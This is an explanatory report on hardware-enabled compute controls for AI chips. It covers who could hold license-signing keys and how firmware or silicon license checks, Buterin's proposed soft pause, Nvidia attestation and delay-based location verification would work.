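# Chipmakers, cloud providers and industry consortia as holders of AI chip authorization keys

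## What is an AI chip authorization key, and who might hold it?

An AI chip authorization key is a secret key that its holder could use to sign the permissions AI chips would need to keep running at full capacity. Under several proposals for controlling or slowing AI, advanced chips would slow down or stop unless they kept receiving new permissions, so the key holder could take computing power away from users by declining to sign. Some authors want this to enforce export rules, while others want it to back an international agreement or make an emergency pause possible.

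No government, company or international body operates a scheme of this kind today. A treaty could name an international agency as the key holder and still leave the real control with companies, because they design the chips, write the software that starts them and run the data centers that house them.

### Chips, signatures and quorums

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia data center GPU or a Google TPU. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Nvidia dominates their design, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates their fabrication. Many proposals focus on chips because they are physical objects from a few suppliers, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms.

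A digital signature is the electronic counterpart of a seal. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for one particular message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message and came from that private key, but cannot use the public key to produce new signatures. A chip needs to contain only the public key, so taking the chip apart does not reveal the private key.

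A chipmaker here is a company that designs AI chips and supplies their firmware, whether or not it owns a factory. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. Chipmakers already sign it with a firmware signing key, and their chips load only firmware with the right signature. The authorization key would be a separate key, which its holder would use to sign operating licenses, which are expiring permissions to run at full capacity. Different organizations could hold the two keys, although a chipmaker that can replace the firmware may also be able to replace the part that checks licenses.

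Several parties can share the power to sign licenses. A quorum is the number of key holders who must sign together. If six bodies hold keys and the quorum is four, at least four must agree before the chips run, and any three can stop them by refusing. If there are three holders and all must sign, a single refusal stops the chips. Requiring unanimity makes it hard to issue licenses improperly but very easy for one party to block them, so a scheme's designers have to decide which risk worries them more.

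### One license from request to expiry

James Petrie, one of O'Gara's co-authors, gives the clearest account of a single license in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). He describes a chip with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple function the chip cannot work without, such as addition or routing data.

When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so its function does not work. The block generates a nonce, a single-use random 128-bit number, which the chip sends to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner. If the authorizer approves, it signs the nonce with the authorization key to produce a license. The block receives the license and checks it against a public key that the designers have fixed permanently in the circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up by a set amount, and each operation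 uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its function until it receives a license for a new nonce, so an old license cannot be reused.

Petrie favors authorizations that expire over shutdown orders because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. The chip's authorization can still expire there, since that requires no signal.

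The same feature makes the authorizer a point of failure. If the connection broke, chips that need a license every few minutes would soon stop, so Petrie suggests making licenses valid for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. The chips would stop permanently if someone destroyed every copy of the authorization key, which is the reason for keeping encrypted backups in several places. A thief with the key could issue unlimited licenses, so Petrie recommends a quorum of independent parties and separate keys for separate batches of chips.

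This design needs new silicon, so it can't be added to chips already in use. It would take up little chip area (Petrie estimates about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100 for 10,000 blocks). For existing chips, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes offline licensing, in which the chip checks a stored license without needing a constant network connection. As O'Gara and colleagues describe the scheme, each license carries the ID number of one chip and a serial number that must rise each time, so the owner can't reuse the license or copy it to another machine. A meter on the chip measures its work, for example in clock cycles. Once the chip reaches the licensed amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. Petrie judged that existing chips could potentially support this within a year through a firmware update, provided they can verify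 firmware, block a return to older versions and store data securely when the power is off.

Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra functions on its processors, under the name Intel On Demand, and O'Gara and colleagues treat this as a precedent. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA have many of the necessary features. But commercial versions of these features do not usually have to withstand a wealthy attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close this gap. Intel's licenses also control only optional functions, and no one has yet made every chip the AI industry produces depend on another party's signature.

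### Buterin's soft pause

The question of who should hold the key arises most sharply in a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum. *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) defends a philosophy of building defensive technologies without handing more power to central authorities. Critics in the AI safety community had told him that this was fine if strong AI was fifty years away, but much less fine if it was three. He found the objection compelling and considered what regulation he would support if strong AI was that close.

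His first answer was legal liability. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to impose a soft pause, cutting the world's available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment to give humanity time to prepare. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from all three of a set of "major international bodies", at least one of which must have no military affiliation. Consumer hardware would be exempt, which is one reason the target is not 100%.

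Buterin includes the condition about the military because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any government that regulates AI to exempt its own military. For the same reason, he makes the signatures device-independent, so the same three signatures unlock every machine in the world. The hardware could even require proof that the signers had published them on a blockchain. This would make it impractical to keep one data center running while the rest stood idle.

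Buterin's key is very different from Petrie's. In a footnote, Petrie assumes a million chips, each with a thousand security blocks that need two licenses a day, for a total of two billion licenses a day. Buterin's scheme needs three signatures a week for the whole world. Petrie's authorizer can also cut off one customer while serving others, whereas each of Buterin's signers can only sign for everyone or no one. That protects against favoritism, but it makes the soft pause useless for the purpose that CNAS and Petrie's 2024 paper proposed, which was to disable chips after diversion, meaning after someone has moved them to a place or user that export rules forbid. A scheme that can both impose a soft pause and disable diverted chips needs licenses for individual chips, which would let the key holder choose whom to cut off.

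Buterin does not explain how he arrived at the figure of 90–99%. The size of the cut would depend on how much of the world's computing power was in hardware containing the trusted chip, and he writes about hardware that has not yet been produced. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the stock of chips without such a mechanism grows with every year of delay. Buterin calls the idea a stopgap, since what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop about five years later. Coinlive reported that when a critic called the pause naive without military enforcement, Buterin agreed that it was a daunting task but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. In December 2025, after US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centers, Buterin again argued for a "pause button" that could cut computing power by the same amount, according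 to Asianet Newsable.

In the essay, Buterin does not name the three bodies or discuss who would make the trusted chip, who would load the three public keys into it, or who would run the system that delivers the signatures.

### Who signs?

The engineers are not much more specific about who would hold the keys. In Petrie's 2024 paper, which is about export controls, licenses come from "a regulator". The 2025 paper puts the question out of scope in a footnote, but mentions domestic regulators and the countries that are party to an international agreement as two options. CNAS names the manufacturer first, describing a license key that comes periodically "from the manufacturer (or a regulator)".

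O'Gara and colleagues take the basic scheme of license, meter and throttle from a 2024 report by Kulp and others at the research institute RAND. They use the neutral term "license provider" and would allow licensing where national regulation or "corporate policies" authorize it. They call issuing licenses "primarily a policy question, not a technical question". On the technical side, they envisage a system in which several parties issue licenses jointly.

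The mathematics works the same way whoever holds the private key, but O'Gara and colleagues argue that government bodies are better placed than companies to pursue safety, because commercial pressure can push firms to release AI models before assessing the risks properly. They also present chip mechanisms as a way for companies to enforce their own terms of service. Nvidia, for example, could stop customers from wiring cheap gaming chips together for AI training. A chipmaker that had a license system for enforcing its terms of service would already have much of what it needed to pursue safety.

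A signer's role also depends on how much it gets to decide. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chip mechanisms for international agreements, distinguishes agreements that work through fixed rulesets from discretionary enforcement, which could supplement them. A signer bound by a ruleset is close to a clerk, but discretion would make it something like a regulator, even if it is a company.

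### Formal and de facto holders

The formal holder of an authorization key is the party that a law, treaty or contract names as its keeper. A de facto holder is any party that can grant or refuse authorization in practice, whether or not a rule gives it that role.

If a treaty gave the key to an international agency with few engineers, the agency might hire a chipmaker to run the signing service. The chipmaker's software would check each request against the agency's list of approved owners and issue the licenses, two billion a day, without any official reading them. The agency would be the formal holder of the key, but it would remain the real holder only as long as it could detect departures from its list and replace the contractor.

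The power to grant authorization is also separate from the power to refuse it, and these companies do not hold the two equally. A chipmaker might have both, because it decides which public key goes into the chip and, in a firmware-based scheme, writes the code that does the checking. Petrie's remedy for a corrupted design is to audit the design and to take apart and photograph a sample of the finished chips, which requires an auditor who can do this.

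Cloud providers own or lease AI chips in bulk and rent out their use. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Others, called neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips; CoreWeave is one example. A provider can close a customer's account or decline to pass on a chip's request for a license, since in Petrie's design the request probably travels through the chip's owner. But it cannot make an unlicensed chip run without breaking the licensing mechanism. Google is also a chipmaker, because it designs its own chips and rents them out.

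An industry consortium is a body through which companies agree on common standards and sometimes run shared services. One example is the Trusted Computing Group, which publishes the specification for the security chip found in most personal computers. A consortium has no chips of its own to switch off, so its influence would come from writing the standard for what every chip must check, or from running the signing service for its members. It might qualify for a key under Buterin's conditions, which require a major international body without military ties, though he probably had a more public institution in mind.

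## Does control of firmware amount to control of authorization?

Control of firmware amounts to about half of control of authorization. If a chip checks its operating license in firmware, the company that signs the firmware can let the chip run without a license, no matter how many governments share the authorization key. That company would find it much harder to stop a chip that a customer already owns. Building the license check into the silicon prevents the chipmaker from overriding it later, but everyone else then depends on what the chipmaker built.

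### What happens when a chip starts

Nvidia's H100 is the usual example, partly because outsiders have studied it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of its start-up process by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. They had to work this way because Nvidia publishes few specifications and keeps most of the relevant firmware closed.

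A signature check is only as reliable as the code that performs it, so a chip needs starting code that can be trusted without being checked. This code belongs to the root of trust, the part of the chip that holds its fixed keys and checks everything loaded after it. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the root of trust on the H100 and the later Blackwell chips as a small security processor that starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. Nvidia designed this processor but cannot change its read-only memory once the chip is made.

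Next, in secure boot, the security processor checks the signature on another piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That firmware then checks and starts the larger program that manages the GPU. On some boards, a Microchip controller also checks the security processor's own firmware. Nvidia writes and signs all of the GPU's firmware, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), which was written for the company. Neither an owner nor a government can therefore load its own firmware.

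A firmware signature remains valid even if the firmware turns out to have a security hole. Chips therefore have rollback protection, which stores a minimum version number that can only go up and refuses any firmware below it. This needs no new key, since the version number is part of what the chipmaker signs. But as Petrie points out in the 2024 paper on firmware-based licensing, a flawed release remains usable on every chip whose minimum has not yet risen past it.

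The device identity key has a different purpose. Nvidia burns this private key, which is unique to each chip, into the chip's fuses during manufacture. According to Nertney, Nvidia keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. Customers have to trust Nvidia on this. Nvidia also signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

The chip can use that identity for attestation, which means producing a signed statement about what it is and which firmware it is running. Gu and colleagues describe how this works on the H100. The chip mixes its fused secret with a fingerprint of its firmware to derive an attestation key, then uses this key to sign a report containing fingerprints of its components. The recipient of the report follows a chain of five certificates up to a root certificate that Nvidia signed itself. The recipient also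 queries one Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates and another to get the list of correct fingerprints, so believing the report requires trusting Nvidia.

Newer products use the same arrangement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation that leads back to the manufacturer's root of trust. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* explains that each switch in its GB200 systems has a private key stored only on the device, and that Nvidia supplies the certificates that authenticate the switch. Nvidia documentation last updated in March 2026 adds that the external controllers on its hardware carry certificates rooted in Nvidia's own, and that Nvidia supports no alternatives.

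Other companies do this too. *Ascend-CC* (2024) describes a design for Huawei's Ascend processors in which the vendor embeds a root key during manufacture, and the chip checks at start-up that the manufacturer has signed its firmware. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a similar sequence for the British company Graphcore's chips, in which a fixed first program checks the next one against Graphcore's firmware signing key. Chipmakers have good commercial reasons to build chips this way, since customers don't want a thief or a rogue technician to be able to replace the firmware. But it also means that these chips already accept only firmware signed with a key their chipmaker holds.

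### A license check inside the firmware

Petrie's 2024 design adds a license check after secure boot. The firmware searches the chip's memory for a valid, unused license, and the chip will not compute without one. The paper's example license, which the regulator signs with its own private key, allows 10^15 clock cycles on one particular chip. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use it up in just under six days.

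To check the regulator's signature, the chip needs the regulator's public key. Petrie puts that key in the firmware file, which the chipmaker signs. If the chip's owner or anyone else without the chipmaker's signing key substituted another public key, the signature would no longer match and the chip would reject the file. The chipmaker could substitute another key and sign the file again.

The design depends on firmware verification, rollback protection and secure permanent memory. Petrie offers a substitute only for the memory: a chip without it could request a new license each time it starts, instead of keeping a record of used ones. Petrie gives medium importance to attestation, duplicate meters and tamper-evident packaging. Attestation would let the regulator confirm that an owner had installed the new firmware and wasn't hoarding licenses, while the other two would make physical interference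 harder.

Petrie concluded from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 has the essential features, but couldn't tell how much secure memory was free. There might be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each license used one bit and allowed 10^15 cycles, 100 bits would cover about 19 months of continuous work. Petrie proposes issuing larger licenses, which would save memory but make the mechanism slower to act, since a chip with six months of allowance will run for six months after the regulator stops signing.

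An update can add all of this because only code is missing, and the chip will accept new code that the chipmaker has signed. The update could ship with Nvidia's driver releases, which Gu and colleagues note usually include the GPU's main firmware. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Petrie thinks the work is probably simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its cards in 2021, because the license check doesn't have to distinguish one kind of computation from another.

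New chips could leave the factory with the licensing firmware installed and the minimum version set so that nobody could install older firmware. Chips already sold would be harder to update. Petrie suggests legally requiring the update if possible, and otherwise making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases.

Petrie wanted the regulator, rather than chipmakers, to decide who gets a license. The regulator would sign the license, and the chipmaker's servers would only pass it on. This would prevent chipmakers from approving licenses by accident, as Petrie says, but it would not stop a chipmaker that acted on purpose.

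### Any four of six countries, or the chipmaker

The US congressman and physicist Bill Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, argues for sharing the authorization key among the democracies that control the choke points in chip production. In his example, six countries each hold a key and any four of them can issue a license. He wants to avoid depending on any one government, because others might stop trusting it or, as he worries in Taiwan's case, it might not survive a war. Foster cares most about who owns the key that issues licenses. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) similarly claims that whoever holds the license signing key "the governor trusts" is the governance authority.

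That claim depends on the words "the governor trusts". Some part of the chip has to contain the six countries' public keys and the rule that four signatures are enough. If that part is firmware, the keys and the rule are data in a file that the chipmaker signs. The chipmaker could sign another version that lists only its own key and requires one signature, or a version with no license check at all. Secure boot checks only that the chipmaker signed the file, so the chip would accept either version even if the chipmaker wasn't supposed to sign it.

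So the real rule in such a scheme is that a chip may run if any four of the six countries agree, or if the chipmaker alone wants it to. Requiring all six to agree would make it harder for the countries to authorize a chip but would not constrain the chipmaker. Petrie and Aarne (2025) acknowledge the general point in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, where they write that an update can change which parties may approve later updates. Foster comes close to it when he says that his scheme needs a start-up sequence nobody can bypass, and that whether the chip has one is probably a firmware choice by Nvidia. He found Nvidia's public documents ambiguous on this.

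A chipmaker could also write firmware that skips the license check only on chips with certain device numbers. This would allow the favoritism that Buterin's device-independent signatures are meant to prevent.

Rollback protection would not block the override release, because its version number would be higher than the previous one. Attestation is more promising because changed firmware has a different fingerprint. A regulator that kept its own list of approved fingerprints, instead of fetching the list from the chipmaker, could spot an unfamiliar version. But an unlocked chip no longer needs licenses, so its owner has no reason to send the regulator reports. A dishonest chipmaker could also certify keys that are not inside real chips and use them to sign false reports that approved firmware is running.

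A large override would still be difficult to hide. The regulator would know roughly when each registered chip's allowance should have run out, and would notice if thousands of owners stopped applying for licenses while their data centers kept drawing power. Inspectors could then visit, but the regulator could not turn the chips off again. Other governments might deter or punish an override, but the licensing scheme itself can't prevent one.

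A chipmaker can override the authorization check only on its own chips. Nvidia's signature doesn't work on a Huawei processor, so a worldwide scheme would have as many potential overriders as there are chipmakers. But Nvidia has so much of the market that its signature alone could undo most of a soft pause.

The check could also sit outside the chipmaker's firmware. Petrie and Aarne note that several manufacturers supply components for each accelerator, and they consider putting the checking logic in a network controller or a separate processor. Whoever signed that component's firmware could then override the check, unless the component accepted only updates signed by several parties.

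Finally, parties other than the chipmaker might get past a firmware check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges firmware-based licenses on current chips very unlikely to be secure against states, though cameras and other ways of detecting tampering might compensate. But attackers who rely on physical access can only attack hardware they can reach, and their methods may be unreliable across thousands of chips. A signed firmware release works on every chip of a given model, at almost no cost per chip.

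### Why unlocking is easier than disabling

An owner whose chip has stopped because it lacks a license will gladly install firmware that makes it run again. The chipmaker only has to publish the file or send it to one customer.

Nvidia once demonstrated this by mistake. In 2021 it sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that slowed itself down when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia had promoted this limit as a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up software, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. It then released a driver for developers containing internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, but people already had copies. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce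 RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* reported that cards shipping from mid-May would not work with the faulty driver. People with older cards could still use it.

This was a driver rather than firmware, and nobody's security depended on it. Still, in this case a vendor's own release undid its restriction, and the vendor could restore the restriction only on new products.

A chipmaker can sign firmware that stops a chip from computing, but someone has to install it, and the owner won't. Petrie and Aarne note that operators can avoid any restriction delivered through voluntary updates by staying on the old version. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds that if nobody can force updates, users will install only those that give them more options, so the rules can get looser over time but never stricter.

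Chipmakers have some ways around this. Nvidia, for example, delivers firmware together with drivers, so it could put an unwelcome restriction in a release that customers want for other reasons, and raise the minimum version so that they could not return to an earlier one. This would probably work once, but large cloud providers can test a release on a few machines before installing it on the rest, and after one such surprise they would be very careful about the next release.

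Nvidia can also revoke a chip's certificate. Nertney explains that the company's attestation service rejects evidence from any chip with a revoked certificate in its certificate chain. The chip can still compute, so its owner would mainly lose customers who require attestation before they trust a machine with confidential data.

Withholding a license is much more powerful than any of these, because the allowance runs down whether or not the owner cooperates. License signers can also use this power to make owners update their firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each license specify a minimum firmware version, so that owners have to install the update to get the next license. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) likewise lists forcing users to update as one purpose of offline licensing. But if only the chipmaker can sign firmware, the license signers can only demand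 versions that the chipmaker has agreed to produce. If the chipmaker refused to fix a flaw in the license check, the license signers would have to either leave the flaw in place or let the chips stop working.

All this assumes that firmware keeps working until someone replaces it. Aarne and Petrie describe a treaty design in which each firmware version expires, perhaps after three months, and the device locks itself unless its owner installs a new one or the treaty's approvers extend the old one. In their design, states would sign the updates. If a chipmaker were the only signer of expiring firmware, it could disable the chips by not signing the next version. It would then have both powers, and the separate authorization key would hardly matter.

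With ordinary firmware, a chipmaker could not begin a soft pause on its own, because it could not make owners install firmware that stopped their chips. But it could end a pause at any time, so governments would need the consent of each large chipmaker for as long as the pause lasted.

Export controls are less exposed to a chipmaker misusing its control of firmware. A regulator could stop renewing licenses for a diverted chip, and whoever had the chip could then use it only with the chipmaker's help or after a successful physical attack. By helping, the chipmaker would break the law for a smuggler's benefit, and the unlocked chips would be evidence against the company.

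### Moving the check into the silicon

The embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in September 2025 removes the firmware override by replacing the single check in firmware with thousands of security blocks that each perform their own check. Petrie intended it to defend against physical attack. Attackers usually need to find only one weakness, but here they would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions those blocks control.

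The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or a little under 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, hence Petrie's estimate of 0.5%. Petrie warns that fitting so many blocks into a layout could still complicate the design.

Control of authorization depends on where the public keys are stored. Petrie puts them in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the pattern the factory prints on the chip. Firmware may still collect each block's random number and bring back the license, but the blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted. If a chipmaker signed firmware containing a different list of keys, the blocks would still use the keys in the silicon.

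This reverses the earlier result, where the check was in firmware and the chipmaker could always use its signature to start a chip but couldn't easily use it to stop one. With the check in the blocks, the chipmaker can't use its signature to start an unlicensed chip. At most, it could stop a chip by signing firmware that didn't deliver the licenses, and only if the owner installed that firmware.

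The chipmaker's influence moves to the design stage, when its employees have to put the right public keys into the chip. If six countries supplied six keys, a dishonest designer could add a seventh. Even if the designer were honest, nobody could revise the list afterward. Existing chips would continue to accept the signature of a country that had left the agreement, and a new member would have no say over chips made before it joined. If each batch of chips had its own authorization key, as Petrie recommends, each batch would presumably need its own version of the printed pattern.

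Some of Petrie's backup designs give the manufacturer a more direct role. In case quantum computers or new mathematics defeat public-key signatures, some blocks would use a secret key shared by the block and the authorizer. Whoever loads those secrets into the chips, in a trusted facility, could keep a copy and use it to produce valid licenses for those blocks. The copy would not be enough to run a whole chip that also had public-key blocks. Petrie accepts that outsiders would have to examine closely how the secrets were loaded, as well as the design and the manufacturing, before they could trust the system.

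A chipmaker also decides what goes into its next product. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. They add one to four years for building new security hardware into all leading designs, and so estimate that protected chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the rest.

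The same turnover could undo the scheme without any firmware trick. If a chipmaker left the security blocks out of a later generation, the authorization key would still work on the old chips, but within about four years those chips would no longer matter much for frontier AI. Governments could require the blocks by law, but the law would have to cover every new design for as long as the scheme was meant to last.

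For now, even starting work on Petrie's blocks requires the chipmakers' cooperation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts the blocks in a category of on-chip metering that still requires research and development, and cites the lack of working prototypes. Petrie says the design needs substantial work from the leading chip designers.

### What auditors could verify

Petrie's two safeguards against a corrupt design, auditing the layout and photographing sample chips, check different things, and readers could easily overestimate what the photographs show.

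With the complete layout, an auditor could read the public keys from the pattern and confirm that they were the countries' keys, with no extras. A block of 40,000 transistors is small enough to study closely. Petrie also wants auditors to confirm that every path for data and computation passes through several blocks, so that no part of the chip can do useful work without a license. This is a far bigger job because it covers all 80 billion transistors, and it requires the chipmaker to show its most valuable trade secrets to auditors chosen by foreign governments.

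Photographing finished chips shows whether the factory made what the layout specified. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the usual method. Technicians polish or etch away one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with those of a reference chip. They can do this for only a small number of chips, and the process destroys them.

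Testing even a small sample of chips can detect tampering. Aarne and Petrie consider testing one finished device in every thousand. If someone has slipped *n* altered chips into production and inspectors test a fraction *p* of all chips, the chance that they test at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a sampling rate of one in a thousand, that chance is less than 10% for 100 altered chips and 63% for 1,000, the figure Aarne and Petrie report. Detection is practically certain for 10,000, the scale of misuse that Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent.

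These figures hold only if the tests always recognize an altered chip. Aarne and Petrie also allow for imaging only some of the sampled devices to save money. If inspectors imaged one in ten of them, the chance that imaging would catch at least one of 1,000 altered chips would fall from 63% to about 10%.

Sampling does not protect against a flaw that the chipmaker put in the layout itself, because every chip would contain the flaw and still match the reference. Aarne and Petrie worry that reviewers may fail to recognize such a weakness even when they see it. They mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They prefer to have designers from countries that distrust each other work together and justify each choice as they make it, because reviewing only the finished design is much harder.

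Outsiders have nothing close to this kind of access. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million control register locations on an H100 in its confidential mode, and 1,042 still returned values. Public documentation does not explain what all of these locations do, and the researchers asked Nvidia to be more open about them. They were testing a commercial security feature on a chip they could buy. Auditors acting for a rival government would want to know far more, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists distrust of a chip's designers and manufacturers as a major obstacle to any US-China agreement that relies on chip security.

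That work also notes a drawback of putting the check in hardware, where flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. A mistake in the security blocks could remain in millions of chips until their owners retired them. A chipmaker can correct a firmware mistake within weeks, but only because it has the signing power that would also let it remove the license check. Auditors would have to examine a silicon design only once per generation, but they would have to examine every firmware release and would still need a way to stop the chipmaker from signing one they had never seen.

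## Are chipmakers technically able to run authorization?

Nvidia could probably run an authorization service for its own chips, since it already operates most of the parts. It checks the identity of individual chips over the internet, leases software licenses that expire, and delivers signed firmware to customers worldwide. It has not yet combined these into a system in which a data center chip stops working without a signature. The bigger doubt is whether Nvidia could keep its keys secret, because hardware companies have repeatedly lost control of signing keys, and in some cases nobody could cancel the lost key.

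### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data center GPUs, is the closest thing to a worldwide register of working AI chips. When Nvidia first described it in December 2025, it was an optional tool for keeping large fleets running well. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on the machines that house the GPUs. The agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, and the customer views them on a dashboard.

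In its post launching the finished service, Nvidia says the agent collects data on power use, temperature, utilization, memory errors, the state of the links between chips, and driver and firmware versions. Most of this helps operators find failing hardware. Utilization would also interest a license issuer, since it shows how hard a chip is working. But the agent runs on a computer that the chip's owner controls, so the owner could alter it to report false numbers.

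The integrity check is harder to fake. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware, and the chip signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service compares the measurements with reference values that the company recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day, or whenever the customer requests it. It works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, though older Hopper chips, including the H100, can still join the rest of the monitoring.

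Other companies can evaluate these reports themselves, but they still need Nvidia's data. Intel, for example, sells a competing verification service that can evaluate evidence from Nvidia GPUs on a customer's own premises, but even then the service gets the correct firmware fingerprints and the status of the certificates from Nvidia. So Nvidia already tells anyone who asks whether a particular chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, which a license issuer would want to know before signing.

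### How signal delay bounds a chip's location

Fleet Intelligence also estimates a chip's location. An Nvidia official quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) said it uses the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and is about as precise as other internet-based location services. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the system now in use the same way.

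The method depends on the speed of light. A server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. The essay *AI Compute Governance* gives the speed of light as 300 kilometers per millisecond and the speed of a signal in optical fiber as about 200. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the message had at most *t*/2 milliseconds to travel each way. The chip is therefore no more than 150*t* kilometers from the server, or 100*t* kilometers if the signal went through fiber.

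Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 kilometers from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. If the chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds, it is at most 1,800 kilometers away and can't be in Hainan, whatever route the signal took.

Winding cables, busy equipment and owners who deliberately hold back the reply all add delay, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply therefore rules out distant places, but a slow one proves very little. This suits a rule that requires owners to show that their chips are where they should be. It is less useful for finding a chip whose owner is hiding it, although IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* includes locating a chip with no prior idea of where it is among the things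 regulators might want.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the precision at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), while the campaign group CAIS Action Fund puts it at about 50 miles. Either precision is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably tell one data center from its neighbor. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500 landmarks, which is a modest amount of infrastructure. In the same article, Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, says he doesn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia.

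All of this assumes that the right chip sent the reply. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* identifies this as the main difficulty, because without authentication a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer for a GPU in Shanghai. The usual solution is to have the chip sign its reply with its identity key. Version 1.1 of Nvidia's user guide does not explain how the service times its signals or whether the chip signs the timed message. Researchers have also found weaknesses in attestation itself. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract the key.

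### What the customer controls

Customers control much of Fleet Intelligence, which began as a convenience for them. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the customer downloads the agent, creates the token that enrolls each machine, chooses how long the token is valid and can revoke it. The customer also decides how long the service keeps the data, with a default of 365 days.

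The customer even supplies one kind of location data. Machines belong to "compute zones", which can stand for a data center, a state or a country. A zone is a label for where the customer says a machine is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* presents these zones as evidence that the software can detect where hardware is, which seems to be a misreading. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, a newer page of the guide, the agent has passed this label to the service since version 1.4.2, and users can no longer assign it on the dashboard. But the customer still tells the agent what the label should be.

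Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can confirm what it collects. This is less useful to an auditor, who needs to know which program the owner is actually running.

### The announcement of November 30, 2026

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, and that the service covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs. The requirement is meant to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the customers' records feed into those audits.

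Nvidia had apparently been moving in this direction for some weeks. On November 6, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that providers in the region had to enroll to become official Nvidia cloud partners.

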